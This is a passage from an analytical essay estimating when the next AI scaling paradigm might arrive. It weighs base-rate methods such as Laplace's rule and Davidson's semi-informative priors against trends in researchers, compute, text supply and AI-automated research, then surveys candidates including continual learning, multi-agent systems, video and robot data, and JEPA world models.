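Sevilla and Erdil show the same effect with large earthquakes in Chile. Using the last three, their prior without the imaginary event gave a 62% chance of another within 7.5 years, while an older rule applied month by month gave 76%. Using 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, their prior gave 56% and the older rule, applied year by year, about 60%. The lists of paradigms are closer to the three-earthquake case, so part of any forecast comes from the prior rather than the history of AI.

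They also warn that their recommended formula is too optimistic when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. The Lindy rule has the same limitation.

### Hindsight in the lists

People write these lists after the fact and notice recent changes in more detail than old ones. Someone writing in 2050 might remember deep learning and the transformer but treat RLHF and reasoning as minor refinements of language models. Nobody has shown that RLHF passes the compute test, and if we leave it off Morris's list, the chance of a new paradigm within three years falls from 47% to 35%. If we also leave off reasoning, the chance falls to 19%.

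But the list may also be missing something recent, since RLHF took five years after its first paper to become famous. If a similar paper came out in 2025 and a list made in 2030 would include it, Morris's list should have one more arrival, which raises the chance to 58%.

The lists also include only methods that ended up in today's chatbots. They leave out methods that improved with compute in other areas, such as game playing, but were not used in language models. This is reasonable for forecasting paradigms that change the main trend in AI, but it makes the lists less useful for predicting whether researchers will find any new method that scales, because we don't know how many such methods the lists omit.

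### Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors

None of these calculations includes a judgement about how hard paradigms are to find. Tom Davidson shows how to add one in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. He was forecasting AGI, but his method can also be used for scaling paradigms.

He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, the older rule in the earthquake example. If something has failed to happen in n trials, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next. This is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If each year since 1956 counts as a trial, AGI had failed to arrive 64 times by 2020. The rule then gives it a 1/66 chance of arriving in the following year and about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

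Davidson rejects this answer because in 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. With months as trials instead of years, the chance within ten years would have been 99%. Sevilla and Erdil's formula removes the dependence on trial length, but it doesn't include the commonsense knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

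In Davidson's version, the forecaster chooses when the clock starts, what counts as a trial, and the chance of success on the first trial, which we can write as 1/N. The forecaster also chooses a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. He mostly uses one. The chance of no success in the next m trials, after n failures, is then

(n + N − 1) / (n + N − 1 + m)

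This is the Lindy rule with N − 1 trials added to the count so far. Laplace's rule sets N to 2, so it adds one. For AGI, Davidson prefers an N of about 300, based on how long other fields took to build the technologies they aimed for, how often technology has transformed society, and how long mathematical conjectures stay open. With N at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from about 20% to about 4%.

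The extra time on the clock equals the median wait the forecaster initially expected. Suppose someone thought in September 2024 that there was a 50% chance of another scaling paradigm within five years. By December 2026 they would have 7.25 years on the clock, and the chance of a new paradigm in the next three years would be 3/10.25, or 29%. The plain Lindy rule gives 57%. An initial median of two years would give 41%, and a median of ten years would give 20%.

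For paradigms, then, Davidson's method mostly changes the question to how long a wait the forecaster expected in 2024. The lists we would naturally use to answer that disagree a lot, as we have seen. His method at least requires the forecaster to state this expectation, which the Lindy rule leaves implicit.

In his central estimate, Davidson also gives an initial weight of 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. A forecaster could do the same for paradigms. If there is now a 10% chance that no further scaling paradigm exists, the 29% above falls to 26%.

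### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that the rule assumes independent trials, while better technology presumably makes success more likely over time. Davidson partly deals with this by defining a trial as a 1% increase in an input to AI development instead of as a calendar year. One version uses the total number of years researchers have spent on AI, and another uses the compute for the largest training run so far.

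| What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI by 2036, central estimate | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 4% | 1% to 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 8% | 2% to 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 15% | 2% to 25% |

Both changes bring the AGI forecast forward because AI research has been growing faster than most fields. Davidson set the chance per trial so that a field whose research effort grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which gives it about 2.5 times as many trials. That makes about 159 failures between 1956 and 2020 and 40 more trials by 2036. The chance of success in those 40 trials is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

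Compute had grown even faster, because chips became cheaper and companies spent more on them. This raised Davidson's central estimate to about 10%. The rest of the increase to 15% came mostly from giving half the weight to a much later starting date, which leaves fewer past failures to count. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) identifies these adjustments and the choice of comparison cases as the most important parts of the framework.

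The same step has less effect on a forecast of paradigms. Davidson took his chance per trial from slower-growing fields, while the rates in the table of lists come from AI's own past, so they already reflect its fast growth. If the number of researcher-years had grown by the same percentage every year, each year would contain the same number of trials, and Alexander's full list would still give 20%. This is close to Alexander's view that a growing number of researchers keeps the time between advances roughly constant.

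The next paradigm should be expected sooner only if growth is faster now than it was over the period the list covers, which is probably true of compute. On Davidson's figures, the largest training run grew by almost 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, or 0.28 a year. If it has grown fourfold a year since then, or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, Alexander's five arrivals took about 21 orders of magnitude of growth, and the next three years will add another 1.8. The chance of a new paradigm in those three years then rises from 20% to 35%.

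The chance of a new paradigm would rise much further if every year of a researcher's work were equally likely to produce one. With research growing 11% a year since 1958, the next three years would contain more than a third as much research as the whole history of the field, and the chance would be 84%. But this assumes that ideas don't get harder to find, and Davidson cites evidence that they do. In the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

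A base rate measured in compute can also give a later date. If the largest training runs grew by only 50% a year from now on, their compute would increase by about half an order of magnitude over the next three years, and the chance of a new paradigm in that time would fall to 12%.

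## Do ideas, data and compute favour a new paradigm soon?

Base rates leave out what might cause a new paradigm. AI companies are hiring quickly, training text is becoming scarce, and AI systems now do some AI research. Facts like these can change a forecaster's view of whether there is another paradigm to find, when someone will find it, or how abruptly capabilities will rise afterwards.

| Argument | What it mainly affects |
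|---|---|
| More researchers and experiments | When |
| Companies look harder once scaling stalls | When |
| Compute growth slows and text runs short | When, and how abruptly |
| AI systems do the research | When, and how abruptly |
| The brain shows that better learning algorithms exist | Whether, and how abruptly |

### More researchers and more experiments

AI companies have far more people and chips than they had when researchers invented the transformer. Tom Cunningham of METR and his colleagues collect the estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Much of that computing power is used for experiments. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to the final training runs of released models.

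The standard reply is that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Bloom and other economists showing that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. AI seems to follow the same pattern. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, while research effort also roughly tripled each year. Under the same relationship, if effort had grown by only 30% a year, algorithmic efficiency would eventually have grown at about that rate too.

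Keeping up the current pace may therefore require fast hiring, which can't continue for long. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have more than a million after five years. The possible need for fast hiring fits Alexander's view that a growing workforce keeps the time between advances roughly constant, but it gives little support to his further claim that advances will come faster.

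The total number of researchers may also be a poor measure of how many people are looking for a new paradigm. If the field doubles in size while the share working on unfamiliar methods falls from 10% to 5%, that number stays the same. Nobody has a good measure of this share, but it may well be falling, since an employee who improves an existing model can show a result within weeks.

Small improvements are weak evidence of how often large ones arrive. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes most algorithmic progress to many incremental changes. If so, more researchers will speed up progress without necessarily producing a new paradigm. Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute most algorithmic progress to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. If they are right, the field could make hundreds of small improvements without finding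 the next large one.

Concentration on language models would matter less if the next paradigm builds on them, as RLHF and reasoning did, than if it starts from scratch. The people who already train language models would be well placed to find a method that builds on them.

### Will companies look for alternatives only when scaling stalls?

Alexander expects that if a paradigm stalls, companies will quickly replace it using proposals they already have. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that the leading companies won't risk pursuing such proposals while language models still improve with scale. On this view, the lack of a new paradigm today doesn't show that none is available.

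The history of o1 supports only part of this. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype of its reasoning method by November 2023, well before GPT-4.5 gave outsiders a reason to doubt that more pretraining was worth the cost, so it was developing the next paradigm while the old one still worked. If companies usually do this, they are less complacent than Alexander suggests, but they also have fewer promising ideas left to try.

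A company can move its compute quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 for security reasons. In the following week, the number of GPUs used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers put more GPUs into other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

But they moved to other models, not to a new way of training them. Testing an unfamiliar method may require new software and data, and a small test can easily mislead. For example, the transformer's lead over older networks was modest in small models. A company with 20 proposals might therefore have to scale up several to find the best. Alexander's "few months of confusion" is plausible if one proposal is nearly ready, as reasoning was in late 2023, but he gives no evidence that one usually is.

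Sceptics of such forecasts argue that the trend in AI capabilities had particular causes, chiefly more compute and data. Forecasters who accept that these causes may stop working but still extend the trend are assuming that new causes will appear in time. The prediction that someone will find something could come true in two years or two hundred. Fusion power, for example, would be enormously valuable, but decades of work have not produced a commercial power station.

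Sceptics are right that demand doesn't tell us when a new paradigm will arrive. Money can pay for more attempts, but it can't guarantee that any of them works. Still, not knowing the date doesn't make a long wait likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks the wait is between 2 and 200 years and is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range. They would give a 9% chance of a new paradigm within three years and a 50% chance within 20. The 9% is well below the 20% to 60% range from most of the base rates, so a sceptic needs a reason for putting so much weight on long waits.

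If Alexander is even partly right, paradigms don't arrive independently of each other, because a new one becomes more likely as the old ones slow down. The overall trend would then be steadier than the Poisson model implies, though the date of the next paradigm would be no easier to predict.

### Slower growth in compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, and that spending on chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these imply that compute grows about 3.75-fold a year, close to the fourfold annual growth in the largest training runs. Spending can't keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, because a company that starts at $10 billion a year would be spending almost $1 trillion a year after five years.

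If spending stopped growing and only chips improved, a thousandfold increase in compute would take 17 years instead of about five. Politics could also slow the growth of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A slowdown would increase the pressure to find a method that gets more out of each operation, but it would also make some methods harder to scale. A method that uses 0.1% of a company's compute can grow a thousandfold if the company moves chips to it from other work, much as happened with reinforcement learning. A method that beats existing ones only in runs 1,000 times larger than today's would have to wait for the chips, which takes 12 years longer in this example.

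Slower compute growth would also make large experiments scarcer. A company may hesitate to spend a tenth of its compute on an unproven method if it can't replace that compute next year. A slowdown would therefore give companies more reason to look for new methods but fewer chances to test them. It's hard to say which effect is larger, so a compute slowdown alone isn't clear evidence that a new paradigm will come early.

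The amount of spare compute also affects how abruptly a paradigm changes what AI can do. If companies already have large data centres when someone finds a method that works at small scale, they can scale it up within months. If the method needs more compute than anyone has, its results will improve gradually as new chips arrive, even if the discovery was sudden.

### A shortage of text

A shortage of text limits pretraining more directly. According to the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.16 came from having too little text. If the 1.4 trillion tokens it was trained on had been all the text in the world, adding parameters could not have removed that half.

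The shortage of text is a good reason to look for methods that need less of it. But companies already have one in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on attempts it writes itself. Genewein and colleagues think that training on such data, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly. Companies may therefore respond to the shortage with more reinforcement learning rather than a further paradigm. That would use up compute quickly, because models learn little from each attempt.

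Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of pretraining text to give a one-off gain, but they think the supply of post-training data could keep growing, with AI systems helping to design the tasks. If so, a shortage of data will hold models back less in subjects where a program can check the answers than in subjects where realistic tasks are hard to build.

A new paradigm could also face its own data shortage. Suppose a method learns from the results of business decisions, and each decision takes six months to show a result. A model that learned only from real companies could go through just two rounds of feedback a year, however many chips it used. Simulation would be faster, but someone would have to build one in which good decisions work for the same reasons as in real life.

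### How much research does AI do now?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI output a day.

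These figures measure activity, not discoveries, as OpenAI acknowledges. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents wrote. Agents still need help with smaller tasks too. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Similarly, human review of code had become Anthropic's new bottleneck by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This illustrates Amdahl's law, that the slowest part of a process limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. If people spend 30% of a project choosing what to do and judging the results, and AI makes the other 70% ten times faster, the whole project becomes only 2.7 times faster. The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes it is on a path where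 efficiency keeps rising while people keep control of the direction.

If better models speed up research enough, each advance could produce the next with no increase in human staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how large this speed-up must be. Based on past data, a developer needs algorithms about 15% more efficient to raise a model by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They also assume that 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. So if a one-point improvement in a model increases research effort by more than 15%, progress should accelerate by itself.

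They then compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high.

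Even if the loop stays below the threshold for runaway acceleration, AI could more than double the long-run benefit of other inputs. At 9% per point, each point gained through more staff or compute would lead to about 1.3 further points before the effect died out.

The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight, each of those would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. However, engineers in the survey reported their own productivity, and research also depends on compute for experiments, which a better model doesn't supply. The estimate is good evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average over this period, but weak evidence about the next year.

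### Can AI choose a new direction?

Faster research doesn't necessarily bring a new paradigm sooner. AI helps most when someone has stated a goal and a program can check the result, so Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help more with making models cheaper to run than with designing new architectures. They also show how uneven help could produce a short spurt of progress. Suppose training has two necessary steps that cost the same. If AI makes one ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45%. Making that step free would cut the total by only half.

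Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. They gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra money for GPUs. For each question, a researcher who had worked on the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

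The agents did all the engineering, including debugging GPU systems and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The problems began when the agents tested these hypotheses. They ran small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data, treated negative results as decisive, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

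This habit would be especially harmful in a search for scaling paradigms. A method's advantage may be small until someone gives it much more compute, so a researcher who gives up after one small test would tend to discard the methods that matter most. A million such agents would run many more tests, but they could all make the same mistake.

The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A second agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems on one of the questions, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they plan to repeat the work with newer models.

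AI models' judgement may also be improving. In an Anthropic test described by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding that a whole field should train its models towards a different goal. Wen and colleagues trained models that could often pick the better of two ideas, but the models had not come up with either idea themselves.

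For now, AI probably brings the next paradigm forward mainly by making it cheaper to test and scale up ideas that people choose. This could affect timing a lot if many good proposals are untested, but only a little if the field lacks the right proposal. If agents learn to choose research directions well, progress could become much more abrupt, because a company with one such agent could immediately run thousands of copies.

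### Is there a much better learning algorithm to find?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks there is an undiscovered kind of learning algorithm that is much more powerful than language models. His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns during a person's life.

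Byrnes argues that this algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building the brain have to fit in the genome. Evolution also had little time to add to it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design let people invent farming, science and computers, which evolution had not prepared them for. He thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, so they will struggle to go far beyond what people already know.

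The brain is strong evidence that a system can learn from much less text than a language model needs, so it supports the claim that another paradigm exists. It is much weaker evidence that anyone will find one soon, because even a simple algorithm can be hard to discover. Each extra bit in a program's length doubles the number of possible programs, so a one-page algorithm is one of an astronomical number of programs of that length. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for over a century without finding its learning algorithm.

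Critics also doubt that language models lack the main idea. The cortex may work roughly as a transformer does, building a model of the world by predicting what comes next. The important difference might be in other parts of the brain, such as those that supply goals and rewards. The next advance would then be an addition to language models, as o1 was. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems also weakens the claim about imitation, since it can reward a solution that no person has written down.

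Another reply is that several quite different architectures perform about as well as the transformer, but none does much better. This could mean that they are all close to a limit set by data or compute, or that they share a weakness, since all of them learn mainly by predicting text. In the debate Patel hosted, Charlie O'Neill asked how far transformers with reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip. Nobody knows, and the answer largely determines how much Byrnes's algorithm could improve on transformers.

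Cheaper compute is the best reason to think such an algorithm might come sooner than the history of neuroscience suggests. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. A training run of that size costs about $200,000, and could cost about $30,000 in five years. Many small teams could then afford to test ideas at a scale once limited to large organisations. The estimate of the brain's compute is very uncertain, though, and finding the algorithm may take many runs.

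Byrnes also expects the change to be abrupt. He guesses that human-level AI could eventually be trained on a single gaming GPU, and that a small group might develop it while few people are paying attention. The usual reply is that a weaker version would come first and that, if it was useful, companies would invest in it and improve it in steps that everyone could see.

Byrnes accepts that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly years after they became possible, but he points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. These show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time. However, a wheeled suitcase needs only one good idea, while every AI paradigm so far has needed years of engineering after its first paper. Gradual improvement therefore seems more likely for AI.

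The abrupt case is still worth taking seriously because so many chips now exist. If a method reached human level on one gaming GPU, a company with a cluster like the one that trained Grok 4 could immediately give it at least 200,000 times as much compute. How much the method improved would depend on whether it was also a scaling paradigm, which a demonstration on one GPU would not establish.

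## What are the candidates for the next scaling paradigm?

The main candidates are learning during deployment, large groups of agents, training on video or robot data, and several proposals for new training objectives or architectures. We can compare them by asking four questions about each:

- What does the developer scale up?
- Has anyone published a curve that keeps improving over several orders of magnitude?
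- Does the method beat existing methods that use the same compute?
- Does a leading AI model use it?

Reasoning did well on three of the four when OpenAI released o1. OpenAI had scaled up reinforcement learning and thinking time, published a curve for each, and used the method in a leading model. Outsiders couldn't check the fourth, which was what the same compute would have achieved in pretraining. But a few months earlier the public had no evidence about o1, so a candidate that scores badly today may be doing well inside a company.

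The third question is the hardest to answer fairly. According to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), a study of how agents benefit from compute should fix its budgets in advance and use the same tasks, model family and tools at every budget. Where possible, the people judging the results shouldn't know which budget produced them. Most of the studies below do not meet these standards.

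### Learning on the job

Developers stop changing a model's weights before releasing it. If a user corrects a mistake, the model can use the correction only while it stays in the context. With *continual learning*, the model would keep learning from its work and retain what it learned.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that current training can't teach many important skills. AI companies are betting that a model trained on millions of automatically checkable tasks will become generally capable. Patel thinks a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt it from the same starting point. Coding is grindable because each copy can have its own identical version of the software. Ordering something from Amazon is just as easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand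 agents trying the same checkout. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have been slower to learn to use computers than to write code.

Developers can build imitation websites for training AI systems, although this currently takes a lot of work. They can't simulate an election or court case this way, and nobody can rerun a real one with one decision changed.

Patel also estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to serving users, and the model learns nothing from that work. If models could learn from it, they would improve with use, and companies would have a large source of training data that they already pay to produce. But work for real customers isn't grindable either, so today's reinforcement learning would learn little from it. Companies would need an algorithm that learns much more from each attempt.

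Others expect continual learning to be easier to solve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that it may not be as difficult as it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Beren Millidge was less sure in the debate that Patel hosted in September. He thought AI would probably have transformed the world by 2036, but said that if it hadn't, the most likely technical reason would be poor generalisation and a failure to solve continual learning.

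### Forgetting

A neural network learns by changing the same weights that store its existing knowledge, so new training can destroy old skills. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. *TFGN* (2026), which proposes an architecture to prevent it, describes a Llama model with eight billion parameters that was trained on prose, then Python code, then mathematics. Afterwards, the model responded to prose prompts with Python code.

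The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) calls forgetting the central obstacle to continual learning, and *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as models grow. If that is true in general, it is a serious problem for a scaling paradigm, because making models larger would make continual learning harder.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Six models showed little forgetting after continued pretraining on newer data, and five of them even improved on questions about the period before their original cutoff.

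The two results probably differ because of the training data. A new year of web text still contains prose, code and mathematics, so the model keeps training on its old skills while it learns new facts. The Llama model saw one kind of text at a time. A model that spends six months preparing tax returns would be closer to the Llama case.

Forgetting may also be less complete than it looks. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models learned facts one after another. Some facts no longer showed up in a model's answers but could still be detected in the probabilities it assigned.

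Google's Nested Learning tries to reduce forgetting by letting different parts of a network learn at different speeds. The fast parts handle the immediate context, while the slowest hardly change. Google reported that its prototype, Hope, beat a standard transformer at language modelling and common-sense reasoning. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, says the results don't solve forgetting. He adds that companies trust models partly because their weights stay the same, so a model that worked yesterday should work today. *RADE* (2026) points out that people can sometimes recover memorised text from a model, which would be a serious problem if the text came from another customer.

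### Is a long context enough?

A model might not need to change its weights if it could keep all its experience in its context. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens every working day would accumulate about six million tokens in six months, which a future model might be able to hold. But a company with 1,000 customers who each use such an agent couldn't put all six billion tokens into every conversation. Long context is therefore a better substitute for weight updates when a model has to learn one job than when it has to learn from everyone who uses it. Patel also cites a remark by Amodei that models may get worse at context lengths beyond those they trained on.

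*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests how well agents learn from experience in six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table and column names. It scores higher if it uses fewer queries, so its score should improve as it learns the names. Halfway through, the researchers rename some of the tables.

They ran each agent once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every question, and calculated

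gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context. When the same model kept notes instead, its gain was 18.2%. ACE, a system that updates a playbook after each question, gained only 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system.

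A plain long context beat the systems designed to manage memory. It still left room for improvement, since agents often kept early mistakes after feedback had shown they were wrong. Even a perfect learner would score below 100%, because it would have to use some early queries to learn how the database works. More importantly, Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that changes its weights, so their results don't show whether context is better than continual learning in the weights.

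*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches. Online reinforcement learning, which updates the weights as new experience arrives, adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to unreliable rewards. No single method was best for every kind of change.

A company could also combine external memory with occasional retraining. Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* suggests that this could cover much of what Patel wanted in an earlier essay, such as learning a user's preferences. *TFGN* notes that leading companies already update their main models on very large amounts of new data. Continual learning might therefore arrive gradually, as updates become more frequent. To show that it is a scaling paradigm, a company would have to measure how performance changes as experience from use grows 100 or 1,000 times, which none of these studies does.

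### Many agents working together

Most of the gain from using multiple agents so far seems to come from ordinary test-time compute. A theoretical reason to expect this is that a message from one agent to another summarizes what the first agent knows, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the original material did. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* uses this argument to explain why one agent usually did at least as well as a group. But the argument holds only if one agent can make good use of all the material, and it doesn't apply to agents that each collect new information.

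*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The table shows average scores on four of its six benchmarks.

| Task | One agent | Best team structure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | +81% |
| Web research | 0.318 | 0.347 | +9% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | 0.664 | +6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.346 | −39% |

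In financial analysis, agents could research news and company filings at the same time. In Minecraft, making an object often took only three steps in a fixed order, so a team wasted its budget on coordination. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If this holds for newer models, teams will help on fewer existing tasks as the underlying model improves.

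Kim and colleagues matched the systems' maximum number of reasoning rounds but not the compute they used, so some of the gain in finance may come from extra compute. Their formula identified the best team structure in 87% of the cases held back for testing but explained only 37% of the variation in performance. A developer could use it to choose a structure but not to predict how well that structure will work.

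Whether to split a budget also depends on how quickly one agent improves with more compute, which is the subject of *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026). As a simple illustration, suppose n agents vote independently on a yes-or-no question and divide a budget B equally. Each is slightly better than chance, by an amount proportional to its compute to the power β. The strength of the majority's signal is then proportional to

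√n × (B/n)^β = B^β × n^(1/2 − β)

Adding agents helps only if β is below 1/2, that is, if a single agent gains fairly little from extra compute. It helps even less if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

### Training agents to cooperate

Most of these teams follow a structure that people designed. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to teach four copies of a small model to cooperate. The agents chose when to send and read messages, and all received the same reward if any of them succeeded, with a deduction for the tokens they used.

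In one task, the agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit. The trained agents divided up the branches and reported which ones they had finished. The success rate of four agents fell by 19 percentage points when they could not send messages. Six cooperating agents beat six independently trained ones by about seven points and did nearly as well as eight.

This is a real benefit from cooperation, but a group of six that matches a group of eight saves only a quarter of the compute. To be a scaling paradigm, cooperation would need to keep improving results as the group grew. Jha and colleagues also compared the team with separate agents that each had the same token allowance, not with one agent that had the combined allowance. A single agent could not accidentally repeat a teammate's work.

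In the other task, each agent knew one number, and the team had to list all the numbers in order. The trained teams succeeded 93% of the time with four agents but struggled with 16. If each number has a 98% chance of reaching a given agent, that agent gets all the others' numbers 94% of the time in a team of four, 74% in a team of 16, and practically never in a team of 1,000. Large teams therefore need ways to work without every agent receiving everything. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might give different results.

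*WybeCoder* (2026) provides stronger evidence that coordination can make more compute useful. It measured when starting a second independent copy of a system becomes better than giving the first copy a larger budget. This happened after about 22 model calls for agents working in sequence, and after about 1,200 for a system that divided a programming problem among agents. Coordination therefore extended the useful range about 55-fold, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, though only for one model on one benchmark.

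Much larger groups of agents are already in use. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 agents and later raised the limit to 300 for K2.6. These are company figures, and Moonshot hasn't published the full training method.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. According to OpenAI, the agents reached the proof after about 88 hours. Its staff encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, then used another AI system to pass the best ideas between the groups.

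The result shows that a leading company finds large groups of agents worth paying for. It is unclear how much the groups contributed, because OpenAI also used a new model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and gave the agents the solution to a related problem.

*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) describes a physics search that gives some indication of how results change with the number of agents. On a score where 1 means no strong finding, the best result rose from 7.06 with five agents to 10.56 with 18, but only to 10.76 with 48. The larger groups ran for less time, so these figures mostly compare ways of dividing a similar amount of work.

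### Video and robots

Morris predicts that the next paradigm will come from a new source of data, and in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* he suggests video or robots. He cites an estimate that people upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 263 million hours a year. If half of it contained speech at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would contain about 1.7 trillion tokens a year, more than Chinchilla's training set. But developers can already use transcripts in ordinary pretraining, so video would open a new paradigm only if the pictures and movement taught models something that text doesn't.

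In 2020, Henighan and colleagues found that the loss of video prediction models falls smoothly as compute increases. But a lower loss might mean only that a model is better at predicting pixels. To change the overall trend in AI, training on video would also have to improve abilities such as planning or scientific reasoning. Processing video also takes more compute than processing text, because video fills a model's context much faster.

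Robot data is scarcer. Transformer compares a teenager who needed 50 hours of supervised practice to get a driving licence with Waymo's self-driving system, which has driven more than 200 million miles. If the teenager averaged 30 miles an hour, Waymo needed over 100,000 times as much driving, plus billions of simulated miles. Companies can add chips faster than cars or robots, so this data will probably grow slowly unless simulation can replace most of it.

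### World models

Yann LeCun wants a *world model* that can predict how the world might change, so that a machine can compare the results of different actions before choosing one.

His proposed architecture, JEPA, predicts a compressed description instead of raw data. Suppose a video shows a ball rolling off a table. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the grain of the wood. A JEPA model can ignore the wood and predict where the ball will go. In one test, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before.

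French Tech Journal reports that a newer JEPA model, LeWorldModel, plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models. It has only about 15 million parameters, while Chinchilla had almost 5,000 times as many. We can't tell from good results at this size how JEPA would compare with a transformer at a much larger size.

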